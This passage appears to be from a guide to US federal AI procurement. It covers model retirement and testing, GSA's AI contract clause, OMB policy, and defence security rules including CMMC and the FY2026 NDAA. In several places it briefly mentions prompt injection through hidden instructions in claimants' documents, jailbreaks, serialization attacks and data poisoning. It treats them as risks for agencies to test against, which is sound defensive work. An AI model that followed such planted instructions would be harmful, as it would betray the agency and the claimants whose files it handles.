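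Agencies can't avoid such changes for long. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on 30 November, 14 months after the model's release. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for most generally available models, three months for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews, but it can give less for safety or compliance reasons. It will remove GPT-5 and o3, an older reasoning model, from its standard API on 11 December.

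Cloud hosts may set their own dates for retiring models. Azure Government retires models about 18 months after they launch on Microsoft's commercial cloud, so any delay in reaching government shortens the time agencies can use them. Under that rule, GPT-5.1 would have had only about 13 months left in April 2026, when Microsoft still listed it as new for government.

The effect of a model's retirement date depends on how the agency pays. Microsoft automatically upgrades pay-per-token deployments where a matching replacement exists, as when it moved customers from an early version of GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 in March 2026. It doesn't upgrade reserved deployments. If an agency misses the notices, its caseworkers may end up using an untested model on a pay-per-token deployment, or getting only error messages on a reserved one.

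### Changing models safely

Suppose the letter assistant uses Claude Opus 4.5 through Anthropic's API. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire the model on 22 January 2027 and recommended Opus 5.5 as its replacement. The agency and its integrator could use the 60 days like this:

1. **Fix the version.** The integrator should already be requesting an exact, dated version of the model, and keeping a record of the prompts, filters and settings that go with it. This stops a new version from arriving unnoticed and gives the agency something to compare with the replacement.
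2. **Run regression tests by 11 December.** These are tests that the old model has passed, repeated to see whether anything has become worse. They should include 300 closed cases, documents with hidden instructions, and attempts to open another claimant's file. The agency should decide beforehand which failures would stop the change.
3. **Run both models until the end of December.** Opus 5.5 drafts letters in the background from current cases while caseworkers continue to use the old model's drafts. Experienced staff compare a sample. The integrator also measures speed and cost.
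4. **Switch on 4 January, and keep the old setup.** If serious errors appear, the integrator can return to Opus 4.5 and its old prompts. This works for only 18 days. After that, the agency needs another tested model or has to write letters by hand.

The new model can pass the tests and still make serious mistakes. If it makes none in 300 representative cases, its true rate of serious mistakes could be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Over 200,000 letters a year, that would be 2,000 serious mistakes, so caseworkers still need to read the drafts.

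The agency would have less time to test a replacement model on Azure Government, where Microsoft makes it available only about 30 days before the old model retires, compared with about 90 days on its commercial cloud. The agency could first test the replacement with invented cases on the commercial cloud, then use real claimants' files on the government cloud in the final month.

The GSA AI clause has its own rules on notice and time for testing. An agency can use that time only if it already has its own test suite, as Zava (2026) argues in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. The tests also shouldn't depend on one developer's tools, because the developer may shut them down. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its testing dashboard to shut down on 30 November, the day Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5.

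### A fallback supplier and a way out

A fallback supplier is useful only if the agency can switch to it the same day. To do so, the agency needs a contract, an authorization that covers the second model, prompts that work with it, and enough capacity. Sending the fallback a small share of ordinary requests each week would show whether it still works. If many customers of a failed service move to the same alternative at once, those without reserved capacity may find it full.

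This costs money and gives another company access to claimants' files. The letter assistant probably doesn't justify it for short outages, because caseworkers can manage without the assistant for two days, but a service that answers urgent calls at night might. Even the benefits agency needs a plan for losing its supplier permanently, if the company fails or the government bans it.

To be able to switch to another product, the agency should keep its own copies of the prompts, test cases and source documents in formats that other products can read. It can't count on taking a fine-tuned model with it. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models along with the models they are based on, and from 6 January 2027 its remaining self-serve customers won't be able to create new fine-tuned models. An agency that had tuned a model on 5,000 old letters would need to keep the letters and use them to train a different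 model elsewhere.

An open-weight model offers more independence, since no developer can withdraw a copy the agency already holds. But the agency would have to find its own servers, and keeping enough of them on standby to handle 12 million tokens a minute would be expensive. If the agency reserved the fallback for the 200 active staff with the most urgent work, it would need only a tenth of that capacity.

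## Meeting the federal contract terms for AI

Since 19 October 2026, GSA has had to include its AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, in new contracts for products built on large language models, the foundation models that read and write text. The clause includes promises to give agencies the warning and access they need to test a new model before the old one disappears. It also limits what companies can do with government data.

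### The policy behind the clause

In April 2025, OMB issued two memoranda on AI: M-25-21, on how agencies use it, and M-25-22, on how they buy it.

M-25-21 sets stricter rules for high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it, then monitor it and give the people affected a way to appeal. The letter assistant probably isn't high-impact if caseworkers decide what a claimant will receive and it only words the letter, but it probably is if it calculates the payment and staff usually accept its figure. The agency is responsible for meeting these requirements, but it needs information from the developer to do the assessment.

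Memorandum M-25-22 told agencies which terms to put into AI contracts. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, says GSA based its clause on this guidance. One term bars a vendor from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. HHS recorded in August 2025 that ChatGPT would train on what staff typed. In a contract covered by the memorandum, the department would have to consent explicitly to that training.

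In July 2025, President Trump signed the most disputed policy, an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". Under the truth-seeking principle, a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. Under the neutrality principle, it should be nonpartisan, and its developer should not deliberately build political judgments into its answers unless users ask for them or can readily see them. The order also requires contracts to make the vendor pay the cost of decommissioning a model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke its terms and didn't fix the breach within a reasonable time.

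In December 2025, OMB explained in M-26-04 how agencies should apply the principles. Agencies should ask vendors for documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a model card, which describes a model's intended uses and test results. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies.

Neutrality is difficult to write into a contract because a model's answers change with the wording of the question and people disagree about which answers are neutral. A developer can much more safely promise to test for political slant and share the results than promise that its model will have none.

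### From March to September

GSA published its first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026, five days before OMB's deadline. GSA allowed two weeks for comments and planned to add the clause to every new and existing contract on its Multiple Award Schedule, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026).

The draft covered much more than data protection. GSA (2026) would have required the clause in any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", whether or not a language model was involved. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* explains that contractors could not have used government data to train models or inform business decisions, or refused to produce an answer because of their own discretionary policies. JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* notes that they would have had to license their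 systems for "any lawful Government purpose". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* puts the draft in context: the administration had just ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company's dispute with the Defense Department over almost the same words.

GSA also proposed to ban any AI component that a non-American entity had made, developed or controlled. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), a group of companies that sell to government, objected that modern AI systems depend on overseas developers and open-source software from around the world. The ban's literal wording could have excluded an American model for using one software library maintained in Germany.

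GSA postponed the clause, extended the comment period to 3 April and published a new draft on 17 June. Crowell & Moring describe substantial concessions. GSA capped decommissioning costs, promised written notice and a chance to fix problems before a termination for cause, and protected trade secrets and data the contractor already had. The PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed a narrower licence and a switch from the ban on foreign components to risk-based screening.

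However, GSA's June draft created a new difficulty by requiring the prime contractor to pass the clause down to every developer, operator, integrator and service provider in the supply chain. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) pointed out that some of these companies might not be party to the government contract. A developer that published a model's weights for anyone to download could have had duties to an agency with which it had no contract.

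GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft and issued the current clause at the end of September.

| Issue | March draft | June draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | All AI | Language models that process government data | Products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Foreign AI | Ban on foreign components | Screening based on risk | Requirements remain, with exceptions for some open models when passing them down |
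| Companies below the prime contractor | Contractor answers for its AI service providers | Duties depend on a company's role | Duties depend on whether it handles government data |
| Political neutrality | Must follow the "unbiased AI principles" | Must follow the principles | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | For performance issues | Until the contractor fixes them | At any time |
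| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

In the memorandum that contains GSA's revised rules, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), GSA's senior procurement executive says the agency doesn't expect to post marked-up changes and encourages readers to compare the old and new texts with AI tools.

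### When the clause applies

The clause covers products the government is buying, such as chatbots, AI agents and document or productivity tools, when a language model is a material feature and the model receives or produces government data. It could therefore cover a word processor with a built-in drafting assistant if staff will use the assistant on agency documents.

Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes the clause as "self-deleting". It drops out of the contract if the contractor uses language models only on its own internal systems, or if the agency neither needs the product's AI features nor uses them on government data. For example, the clause does not apply to a builder who uses a chatbot only to draft emails about a federal office renovation.

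The exception for internal systems may be too generous. Suppose a consultancy's staff analyse complaints for an agency by pasting them into the firm's own chatbot. The complaints are as sensitive there as in a product the agency had bought, but the clause appears not to apply. Rules on controlled unclassified information may still protect some of them. Will reports that the contracting officer can also specify that the clause covers internal tools. An official who expects a contractor to handle sensitive files should specify this before signing.

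The clause also applies only to GSA's own contracts, including the schedule that many other agencies use. An agency that contracts directly with a developer has to write its own terms to comply with OMB's memoranda.

### Government data and usage context

Alston & Bird explain that the June draft defined government data as everything the government submits to a model and everything the model generates under the contract. GSA kept the basic definition but narrowed the second part, which no longer includes technical information generated by the system, the contractor's background data or other companies' proprietary material. Background data can include a knowledge base that the contractor built before the contract or independently of it. For example, if the integrator behind the letter assistant already owned a guide to benefits law, it would keep control of the guide even if the assistant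 quoted it in a letter.

GSA also added a definition of "government usage context", which means records that exist because the government used the model and that, individually or together, reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities. A count of server errors would normally be ordinary technical information. But a developer's usage statistics showing that an agency had tripled its letters about overpayments a month before it announced a crackdown on fraud would reveal the agency's plans, even if nobody at the developer had read the letters.

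The definition resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, proposed at GSA's listening session in July. Tillipman was pleased with the definition, but it creates a practical problem for developers because they use aggregate statistics to plan capacity, set prices and detect misuse, and the individual records in a large set may not look sensitive. A careful developer would keep its government statistics separate and decide who can see them before its sales team requests them.

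Other companies that provide hosting, technical support, security or maintenance may have access to government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. This limit could conflict with a developer's ordinary terms, such as Anthropic's 30-day minimum retention period for its most capable models. Anthropic could argue that it needs the retained records for security, while an agency might reply that they aren't necessary for drafting letters. The parties should settle the question in writing before claimants' files enter the system.

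The clause takes precedence where it conflicts with a contractor's policies, terms of service or click-through agreement, so a developer can't override it by changing the terms on its website. The rest of the developer's terms still apply, and an agency has to read them.

When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and anything it developed specially for the government, unless the agency instructs otherwise in writing. Zava points out that this includes "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", along with backups and other copies. Embeddings are lists of numbers that search tools use to find passages with similar meanings. If the benefits agency had fine-tuned a model on 5,000 old letters, the integrator would have to delete the tuned weights and the searchable copy of the letters as well as the original files. The contractor must also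 document the deletion in writing.

### Flowdown and foreign control

A flowdown is a duty that a prime contractor must pass on to its subcontractors. Under the September clause, a company counts as a subcontractor only if it supplies something in connection with the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data. The prime contractor must pass the clause to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model.

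A change in how a cloud host handles data can bring a developer within the clause. In June, AWS began requiring customers of Claude Fable 5 to share their prompts with Anthropic. A contractor that had treated Anthropic as outside its supply chain would then have needed to reconsider that position.

The prime contractor stays responsible to the agency. It must use best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors. To prove that it has complied, it keeps the flowdown terms, attestations from subcontractors and a record of its vetting. If it learns of a material violation of the clause, it has 72 hours to tell the contracting officer.

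GSA wrote special rules for open models because a contractor often has no agreement with the people who made them. It defined these categories:

- **Fully open model:** the architecture, weights, code and datasets are all available for the public to inspect.
- **Open-weight model:** the weights are public, but the corresponding training code and data are not.
- **Open-LLM component:** a part of a language-model system that is free and open-source software, which anyone may study, change and redistribute.

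A prime contractor doesn't have to pass down requirements on origin, ownership or foreign control for fully open models or open-LLM components. Open-weight models, which include most of the well-known downloadable models, don't get this exception. The distinction makes sense for security because an outsider who has the training data can search it for planted documents, but can learn much less about how a model was trained from the weights alone. Such an inspection is still unlikely for a large model, since few people could afford to search its whole dataset.

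The distinction may also matter less than it appears. A publisher that never handles an agency's data isn't a subcontractor, so a prime contractor that downloads the weights itself has nobody to pass the requirements to. The prime contractor must still meet any foreign-control requirements that apply to its own product. An integrator that wanted to use an open-weight model from Alibaba would have to resolve the foreign-control issue with the contracting officer, no matter who ran the servers.

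### Model changes, testing and suspension

A contractor must notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that makes a model significantly more biased, weakens its guardrails or makes its answers less truthful or useful. According to Zava, the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects the contractor found.

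The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice can arrive long after caseworkers began using the altered model. A contractor that never tests its product could go months without identifying a change. An agency can reduce this risk by writing regular tests into the contract, such as after every model update.

Agencies get more warning when a model is retired or replaced. Before the switch, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the successor alongside the old model for at least 30 days if the successor is a major version, or 15 days if it is a minor one. This does not guarantee the overlap, and the obligation is weaker still when another company controls the retirement date. The contractor must then pass on that company's notice within five business days and use best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. OpenAI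 can retire a preview model with only two weeks' notice. If an integrator took the full five business days to pass that on, the agency would have about a week left, so integrators should avoid preview models in government products.

The government may also run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. It may test the product as its staff use it, and the contractor must use best efforts to provide the necessary tools. Testing the product in use is valuable because filters, prompts and search tools all affect the answers. A model could get excellent results on its own while a letter-writing assistant built on it still quoted last year's payment rates.

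For AI agents and similar products, the contractor must provide a summary of the steps the system recorded, including the sources it retrieved, which models handled the request, and whether human reviewers had access. The agency must be able to obtain the summary through a documented API. The duty covers only what the system does and records, and GSA says the summary is not a faithful account of the model's reasoning. If the product can't provide a required summary when the agency signs the contract, the contractor can offer an interim method while making its best efforts to develop the required summary.

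The government can suspend use of a model at any time, without waiting for a failed test or giving the contractor time to fix a problem. If it terminates the contract for cause, the contractor may have to pay decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the value of the affected task or delivery order. On a $2 million order for an AI assistant, the contractor would owe at most $500,000. If the agency spent $800,000 on removing the assistant and transferring its records, the agency would have to cover the other $300,000.

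### An integrator's document assistant

Suppose an integrator sells the letter assistant to the benefits agency through GSA's schedule. The assistant sends each request, with extracts from a claimant's file, to a developer's API. A cloud host stores the files and runs the integrator's software. The integrator is the prime contractor, so the agency deals with it and may have no contract with the developer or the cloud host.

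| Party | What it owes | Evidence it should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Everything in the clause, including notices, access for testing, and deletion | Vetting records, signed flowdown terms and attestations, dated notices, test results and deletion records |
| Developer | The duties the integrator passes down, including limits on using claimants' data | Access logs, a record of model changes and its evaluations of them, and proof of deletion |
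| Cloud host | Limits on access to the stored files, and the clause itself if the host deploys or operates the model | Staff access logs, a list of backups and proof of deletion |
| Agency | No notices or attestations, but it must decide when to test, object or suspend | Its own test cases and results, copies of notices, and written instructions on deletion |

The host's position is the least certain because it handles government data but might do none of the AI work that triggers the flowdown. The integrator would be wise to apply the same data limits to the host anyway, because the agency will hold the integrator responsible if the host's staff read claimants' files.

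On Monday 1 March 2027, the developer announces that it will retire the model on 30 April. The integrator has five business days, until 8 March, to tell the agency. If the agency gets access to the successor on 15 March, it has 46 days to run its 300 closed cases and decide whether to accept the replacement. The integrator should keep the developer's original notice with its own notice to the agency, so that it can prove when the five days began.

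Meanwhile, the developer updates the old model. On 17 March, the integrator discovers that the assistant now follows hidden instructions in claimants' documents twice as often as before. It must notify the agency by 24 March and explain the purpose of the change, which perhaps only the developer knows. If the developer found the problem on 3 March and told nobody, the agency has gone two weeks without a warning, even though the integrator might not have broken the seven-day rule. The integrator should require the developer to report such findings within a day or two and to explain why it made the change. A large developer may refuse to negotiate special terms with a small integrator, in which case the integrator has to rely more on its own tests.

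The integrator could instead download an open-weight model and run it on the cloud host's servers. The model's publisher would receive no claimants' data and would have no obligations to the agency. The integrator itself would have to evaluate the model, watch for known faults and document the publisher's ownership.

### The objections and what GSA changed

Companies mostly objected to being held responsible for things they couldn't control. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft all worried about how the June draft treated open models and models from other companies. Nvidia argued that the flowdowns would exclude open models from government work, because their publishers couldn't fulfil duties over data they never received. Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, wrote that "obligations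 should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA adopted almost exactly this principle in September, though it didn't extend the foreign-control exception to open-weight models.

Palantir, which sells a platform where customers use models from several developers, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for everything another company's model does. BSA, the software industry group, likewise asked GSA to limit the clause to developers and to exclude most service providers.

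Nvidia asked GSA to exempt publishers that handle no data, and BSA asked it to exempt platforms that don't develop models. If GSA had granted both requests, no company would have had any obligation to the agency for an assistant that a platform company had built on a downloaded model. Some company has to be responsible for the product, and the best candidate is the one that chose the model, connected it to claimants' files and was paid by the government. GSA did soften the prime contractor's duties where the contractor has little control. For example, it asks only for best efforts in vetting subcontractors and in providing another company's successor model.

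Palantir also urged GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that GSA had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule and that the terms were incompatible with normal commercial practice. GSA did not withdraw it. The clause formally applies only to GSA's contracts, which weakens the argument about authority, but so many agencies buy through those contracts that its effect is wider. The commercial objection is stronger. Some companies warned that they might have to sell to government outside GSA, and if many did, agencies would lose the convenience of a common contract.

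The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that contractors can't guarantee a model's neutrality, stop commercial developers from reviewing content or force them to disclose every intermediate step. GSA addressed much of this by requiring only reasonable efforts toward neutrality and limiting summaries of intermediate steps to what a system already records. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, the trade group that had complained about FedRAMP's delays, saw many improvements in the revised terms but said several parts could still discourage technology companies from selling to government.

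Civil-liberties groups focused on political pressure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn signed a letter that named the "unbiased AI principles" as a main concern. After GSA removed the list of principles, Will (2026) recorded their reactions in *‘Hallelujah’*. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT called the final terms a significant improvement but thought an official could still use the wording to "force the hand of a vendor".

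GSA's new wording on accuracy, scientific inquiry, objectivity and uncertainty closely follows the truth-seeking principle in the July 2025 order, but GSA dropped the much vaguer duty on ideological neutrality. Contractors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, and will have to look to the order for the meaning of that phrase. Tillipman said the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually", but noted that GSA can't simply ignore an executive order.

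Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supported testing models for bias but didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. The phrase could cover a chatbot that inserts campaign slogans into benefits letters, which any agency would want to stop. It could also cover one that mentions disability discrimination law to a claimant who hadn't asked about it. The uncertainty matters more because the government can now suspend a model at any time. The June draft tied suspension to performance problems and required it to end once the contractor had fixed them. The final clause therefore gives developers less protection against suspension than the draft they criticised.

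An agency needs to be able to stop using a faulty product quickly, particularly one that writes to people about their income. GSA could keep that power while requiring the agency to explain any suspension in writing within a few days, which would make it harder to use suspension as political leverage.

### A deviation with rulemaking to come

Contracting officers could start using the clause immediately because it is a class deviation, according to Koses. They had to use the revised language in new solicitations from 19 October. Contracting officers decide whether to add the clause to existing contracts. If they do, GSA's rules require "appropriate consideration", meaning the contractor gets something of value in return. GSA also planned to include the clause in Refresh 34, an update to its Multiple Award Schedule, on 6 November.

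Two agencies using the same chatbot may therefore have different rights. One might have signed in August without the clause, while the other signed in November with it and can demand access to a successor model. To find out whether the clause applies, an official should look for its number and date in the contract and any later modifications, rather than rely on the product's name.

The deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or makes it part of the permanent regulation. Making it permanent requires notice in the Federal Register and another public comment period, and GSA has not announced dates. Until then, people can send comments through GSA's website. The treatment of open-weight models and the meaning of "unsolicited ideological content" are obvious candidates for revision. An integrator signing a three-year agreement with a developer now should include a way to update the flowdown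 terms. Otherwise, under a later version, the integrator could owe an agency duties that the developer never accepted.

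## Serving defence and intelligence agencies

GSA's AI clause doesn't apply when the Defense Department signs its own contract with a developer. The department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, has separate rules for cloud services, contractors' office networks and classified systems. Congress has told it to add rules for AI. A developer may have to meet several of these sets of rules for a single product.

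Suppose an army repair depot wants an assistant that answers mechanics' questions about vehicles. A developer supplies the model, a cloud host runs it, and an integrator connects it to the depot's documents. Each company's security requirements depend largely on which documents the depot adds.

### Impact levels for the cloud service

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Its four impact levels are numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6 because the Defense Department merged level 1 into level 2 and level 3 into level 4.

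| Impact level | Data the service may hold | Example from the depot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other unclassified material that needs little protection | Published repair manuals |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | Restricted drawings of an engine |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Maintenance data from a system used to plan operations |
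| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | A list of units whose vehicles are unfit for combat |

Level 2 builds on FedRAMP's moderate baseline. Levels 4 and 5 add defence controls and protected connections to military networks. A level 5 service must also keep government customers separate from other customers. Level 6 requires facilities and staff approved for classified work.

DISA issues a provisional authorization that defence organisations can reuse, as civilian agencies reuse a FedRAMP certification, but the army must still authorize the depot's own system. A developer can rely on an authorized cloud host for the infrastructure, but it needs its own provisional authorization if it runs the model service itself. DISA built its levels around FedRAMP's older labels, so a developer with a 20x certification should ask which level that certification counts towards before promising the army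 a date.

The depot could start at level 2 with published manuals, but it would need a higher level as soon as somebody uploaded a restricted drawing, and staff may not notice when that happens. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that contractors named the department's inconsistent marking of controlled information as one of their main difficulties. If the army hasn't marked the drawing, the mechanic and the integrator's upload filter are both unlikely to stop it. It is safer to choose the level for the most sensitive documents the depot is likely to add in the next year or two.

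### CMMC for the company's own network

Impact levels apply to the service the department buys, while the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) applies to the company's own systems, such as the office network where an engineer opens a fault report from the depot. The contract rule in the Federal Register (2025) requires a contract to include a CMMC level if the contractor will have to use its own systems to process, store or transmit controlled unclassified information or federal contract information. Federal contract information is broader and covers most non-public information that the government supplies or a company produces under a contract. The rule exempts contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf items.

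A developer can therefore reduce its CMMC duties by keeping the department's data off its own network. If prompts and logs stay with the host and no fault reports reach the developer's engineers, the developer may have nothing to assess. The host and the integrator must also check whether their own offices handle the data. Subcontractors that handle it must submit their own assessment results.

CMMC can also affect a developer that has no defence contract. For example, a truck manufacturer that wants to put the army's restricted drawings into a chatbot must use a cloud service that meets FedRAMP's moderate baseline or an equivalent, so the manufacturer will ask the chatbot's developer for evidence that the service complies.

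| CMMC level | What it protects | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic safeguards | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171 | The company, every three years; mandatory outside assessments are on hold |
| 3 | Controlled information that the most capable attackers want | The same 110 and 24 more | Government assessors; on hold |

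The department began Phase 1, which relies on self-assessment, on 10 November 2025. Phase 2 would have required many companies to hire an independent assessor before they could win a contract involving controlled information. On 13 July 2026, four months before Phase 2 was due to start, the department suspended it. The Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) attributes the suspension to the cost to small companies and a shortage of assessors that made the November deadline unworkable. In March, GAO, Congress's auditor, had recommended that the department address outside factors that could impede the programme (GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026)).

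Companies must still meet the 110 requirements. At level 2, a company that falls short on some of them can get conditional status, but it must fix the gaps within 180 days. A senior official must affirm every year that the company complies, and a false affirmation can lead to a fraud case.

Sources disagree about whether the department can still demand an outside assessment. Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*, say it can, at its discretion, under its Phase 1 powers. The Department of War's *About CMMC* says the programme may require only self-assessments for now, alongside "select government-led assessments" of compliance with SP 800-171. The department's account is probably safer to rely on, because it told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from solicitations and existing contracts (Byte Back, 2026). A contract's old terms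 still bind the company until an officer amends them.

A task force from the department's acquisition, intelligence, technology, legal and other offices has been reviewing the whole programme. It received more than 1,100 responses from industry, over half of which favoured the pause. In late October, it outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-running problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

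A developer that avoids defence work may soon have to meet these requirements anyway. In June, the government updated a proposed rule that would apply requirements derived from SP 800-171 to controlled information under all federal contracts. The rule could cover the benefits agency's letter assistant.

### Classified networks

DISA's scale ends at impact level 6, which covers information up to Secret, and intelligence agencies accredit their own Top Secret systems. Accreditation is the equivalent of an authorization to operate for a classified network. A company that keeps classified material on its own premises also needs a facility clearance, and employees who see the material need personal clearances.

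For the developer, the main change is that it hands over a copy of the weights and then loses sight of it. If the army moved the depot's assistant to a Secret network, the work would divide roughly like this:

| Layer | Cloud host | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Impact level | Authorization for the data centres, network and platform | Authorization for the model service, if it runs the service itself |
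| CMMC | Its own office network, if the department's information goes there | Its own office network, on the same condition |
| Classified network | Cleared facilities and staff, isolation from the internet, access logs | Authentic weights, test results, updates, and a few cleared engineers for support |

A developer that normally reviews prompts for misuse can't do so on a network it can't access, so the department or the host has to take over the monitoring. Isolating the network makes it much harder for an outsider to steal the weights, but it also prevents the developer from checking who has opened them. The contract should therefore state who may copy or fine-tune the model, and who must tell the developer if a copy goes missing. Classified users will probably also run older models than everyone else, because somebody has to carry each new version to the isolated network and an official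 has to approve it.

In May 2026, the department announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They include model developers, cloud hosts and the leading maker of AI chips, and some fill more than one role. The department left out Anthropic, with which it was in dispute over limits on military use. Such an agreement lets a company supply its technology, but an official still has to accept the risk of each system that uses it.

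Congress has tried to speed up and standardise that decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1521 of the fiscal 2026 defence act mandates timelines for the officials who authorise the Pentagon's cloud services. For the intelligence agencies, section 6603 calls for policies on testing publicly available models in classified settings, and section 6602 calls for contract terms that let one agency reuse another's AI system. A developer that already supplies one intelligence agency could then have less to negotiate with the next.

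### AI security in the fiscal 2026 defence act

The National Defense Authorization Act is the annual law that sets defence policy. The fiscal 2026 act became law on 18 December 2025, and four of its sections matter most to developers.

**Section 1512** requires a department-wide policy on AI security. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the policy must address prompt injection, model tampering, data leaks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and model extraction, including distillation. It must also address serialization attacks, in which someone hides harmful code in a model file so that the code runs when an engineer loads it. These attacks matter most for downloaded open-weight models. The section also requires a report to Congress on the department's current practices, including staff use of unapproved AI software.

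The policy binds the department but not its suppliers, so a developer would notice it through the questions that officials ask before they authorize a system. For example, an integrator that had already tested the depot's assistant against hidden instructions in uploaded manuals would have an answer ready.

Section 1513 goes further by requiring a security framework for AI that the department acquires. FedRAMP may not cover the cluster where a developer trains its models, but section 1513 clearly does. The definition in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) includes a system's source code, model weights, training data, details of its development methods, and the software used to test it. The framework must also address insider threats, poisoned data and physical security.

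Congress told the department to base the framework on NIST's standards and build it onto existing schemes, including CMMC, as far as feasible. Like RAND's five security levels, section 1513 takes account of who might attack. The strictest requirements apply to the most capable AI systems and must provide protection similar to that for national security systems, which include intelligence and military command systems.

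The department must then put the framework's practices into its procurement regulation or "take other similar action" to bind contractors. It must fit the rules to each company's task, so a host would have to protect the copy of the model it stores, and a developer the original models and the knowledge of how to make more. Until the department writes those rules, developers have no new duties under section 1513.

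The framework may take a while. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026) points out that section 1513 sets no deadline for it, and that CMMC itself grew out of a provision in the fiscal 2020 defence act and took years to come into effect. Congress also chose CMMC as a foundation when outside assessments were about to become mandatory. If the department built the framework on CMMC as it stands after the July suspension, developers would be assessing their own protection against foreign intelligence services.

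Section 1532 bans the department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, from its backer, the investment firm High Flyer, and from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Secretary can grant waivers case by case for research, training and evaluation, or for national security work such as counterterrorism. Section 6604 requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence systems.

The ban is stricter than GSA's clause, which leaves an integrator some room to resolve questions of foreign control with the contracting officer. The ban appears to apply to a Chinese open-weight model even if it runs on an American server, because the model still comes from China even though prompts no longer go there. An integrator that sells the same product to civilian and defence customers will find it simpler to choose a model that both can use. It should also check whether any smaller model in the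 product, such as one that sorts documents, was fine-tuned from a Chinese one.

Section 1533 creates a team to write a standard method for assessing the department's AI models. The assessments will cover performance, testing, documentation, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles. A developer could eventually answer one set of questions instead of a different set from each military service.

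Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, identify two weaknesses in the act. First, the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems, but developers release new models many times a year, so a model in use when the act passed could be replaced before the department assesses it. Second, the act defines a major system as one with at least 500 users in the department each year. The depot's assistant might qualify, but a far more powerful system that 40 analysts use to recommend targets would not. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress ask the department how it plans to assess such systems.

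### Deadlines met and missed

| Requirement | Due date |
|---|---|
| Section 1533: set up the assessment team | 1 June 2026 |
| Section 1512: AI security policy | 16 June 2026 |
| Section 1513: progress update to Congress | 16 June 2026 |
| Section 1512: report to Congress | 31 August 2026 |
| Section 1533: finish the assessment framework | 1 June 2027 |
| Section 1533: finish assessing major systems | 1 January 2028 |
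| Section 1513: security framework | No date |

The first four dates have passed, and there appears to be no public confirmation that the department met any of them. It may have met them without saying so publicly, because the update and the report go to congressional committees and neither section 1512 nor section 1513 requires the department to publish them. A developer can't prepare for the section 1512 policy without seeing it, but it can ask the contracting officer whether the policy exists and whether it affects the contract. In the meantime, it can inventory everything section 1513 covers.

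### Pressure to buy faster

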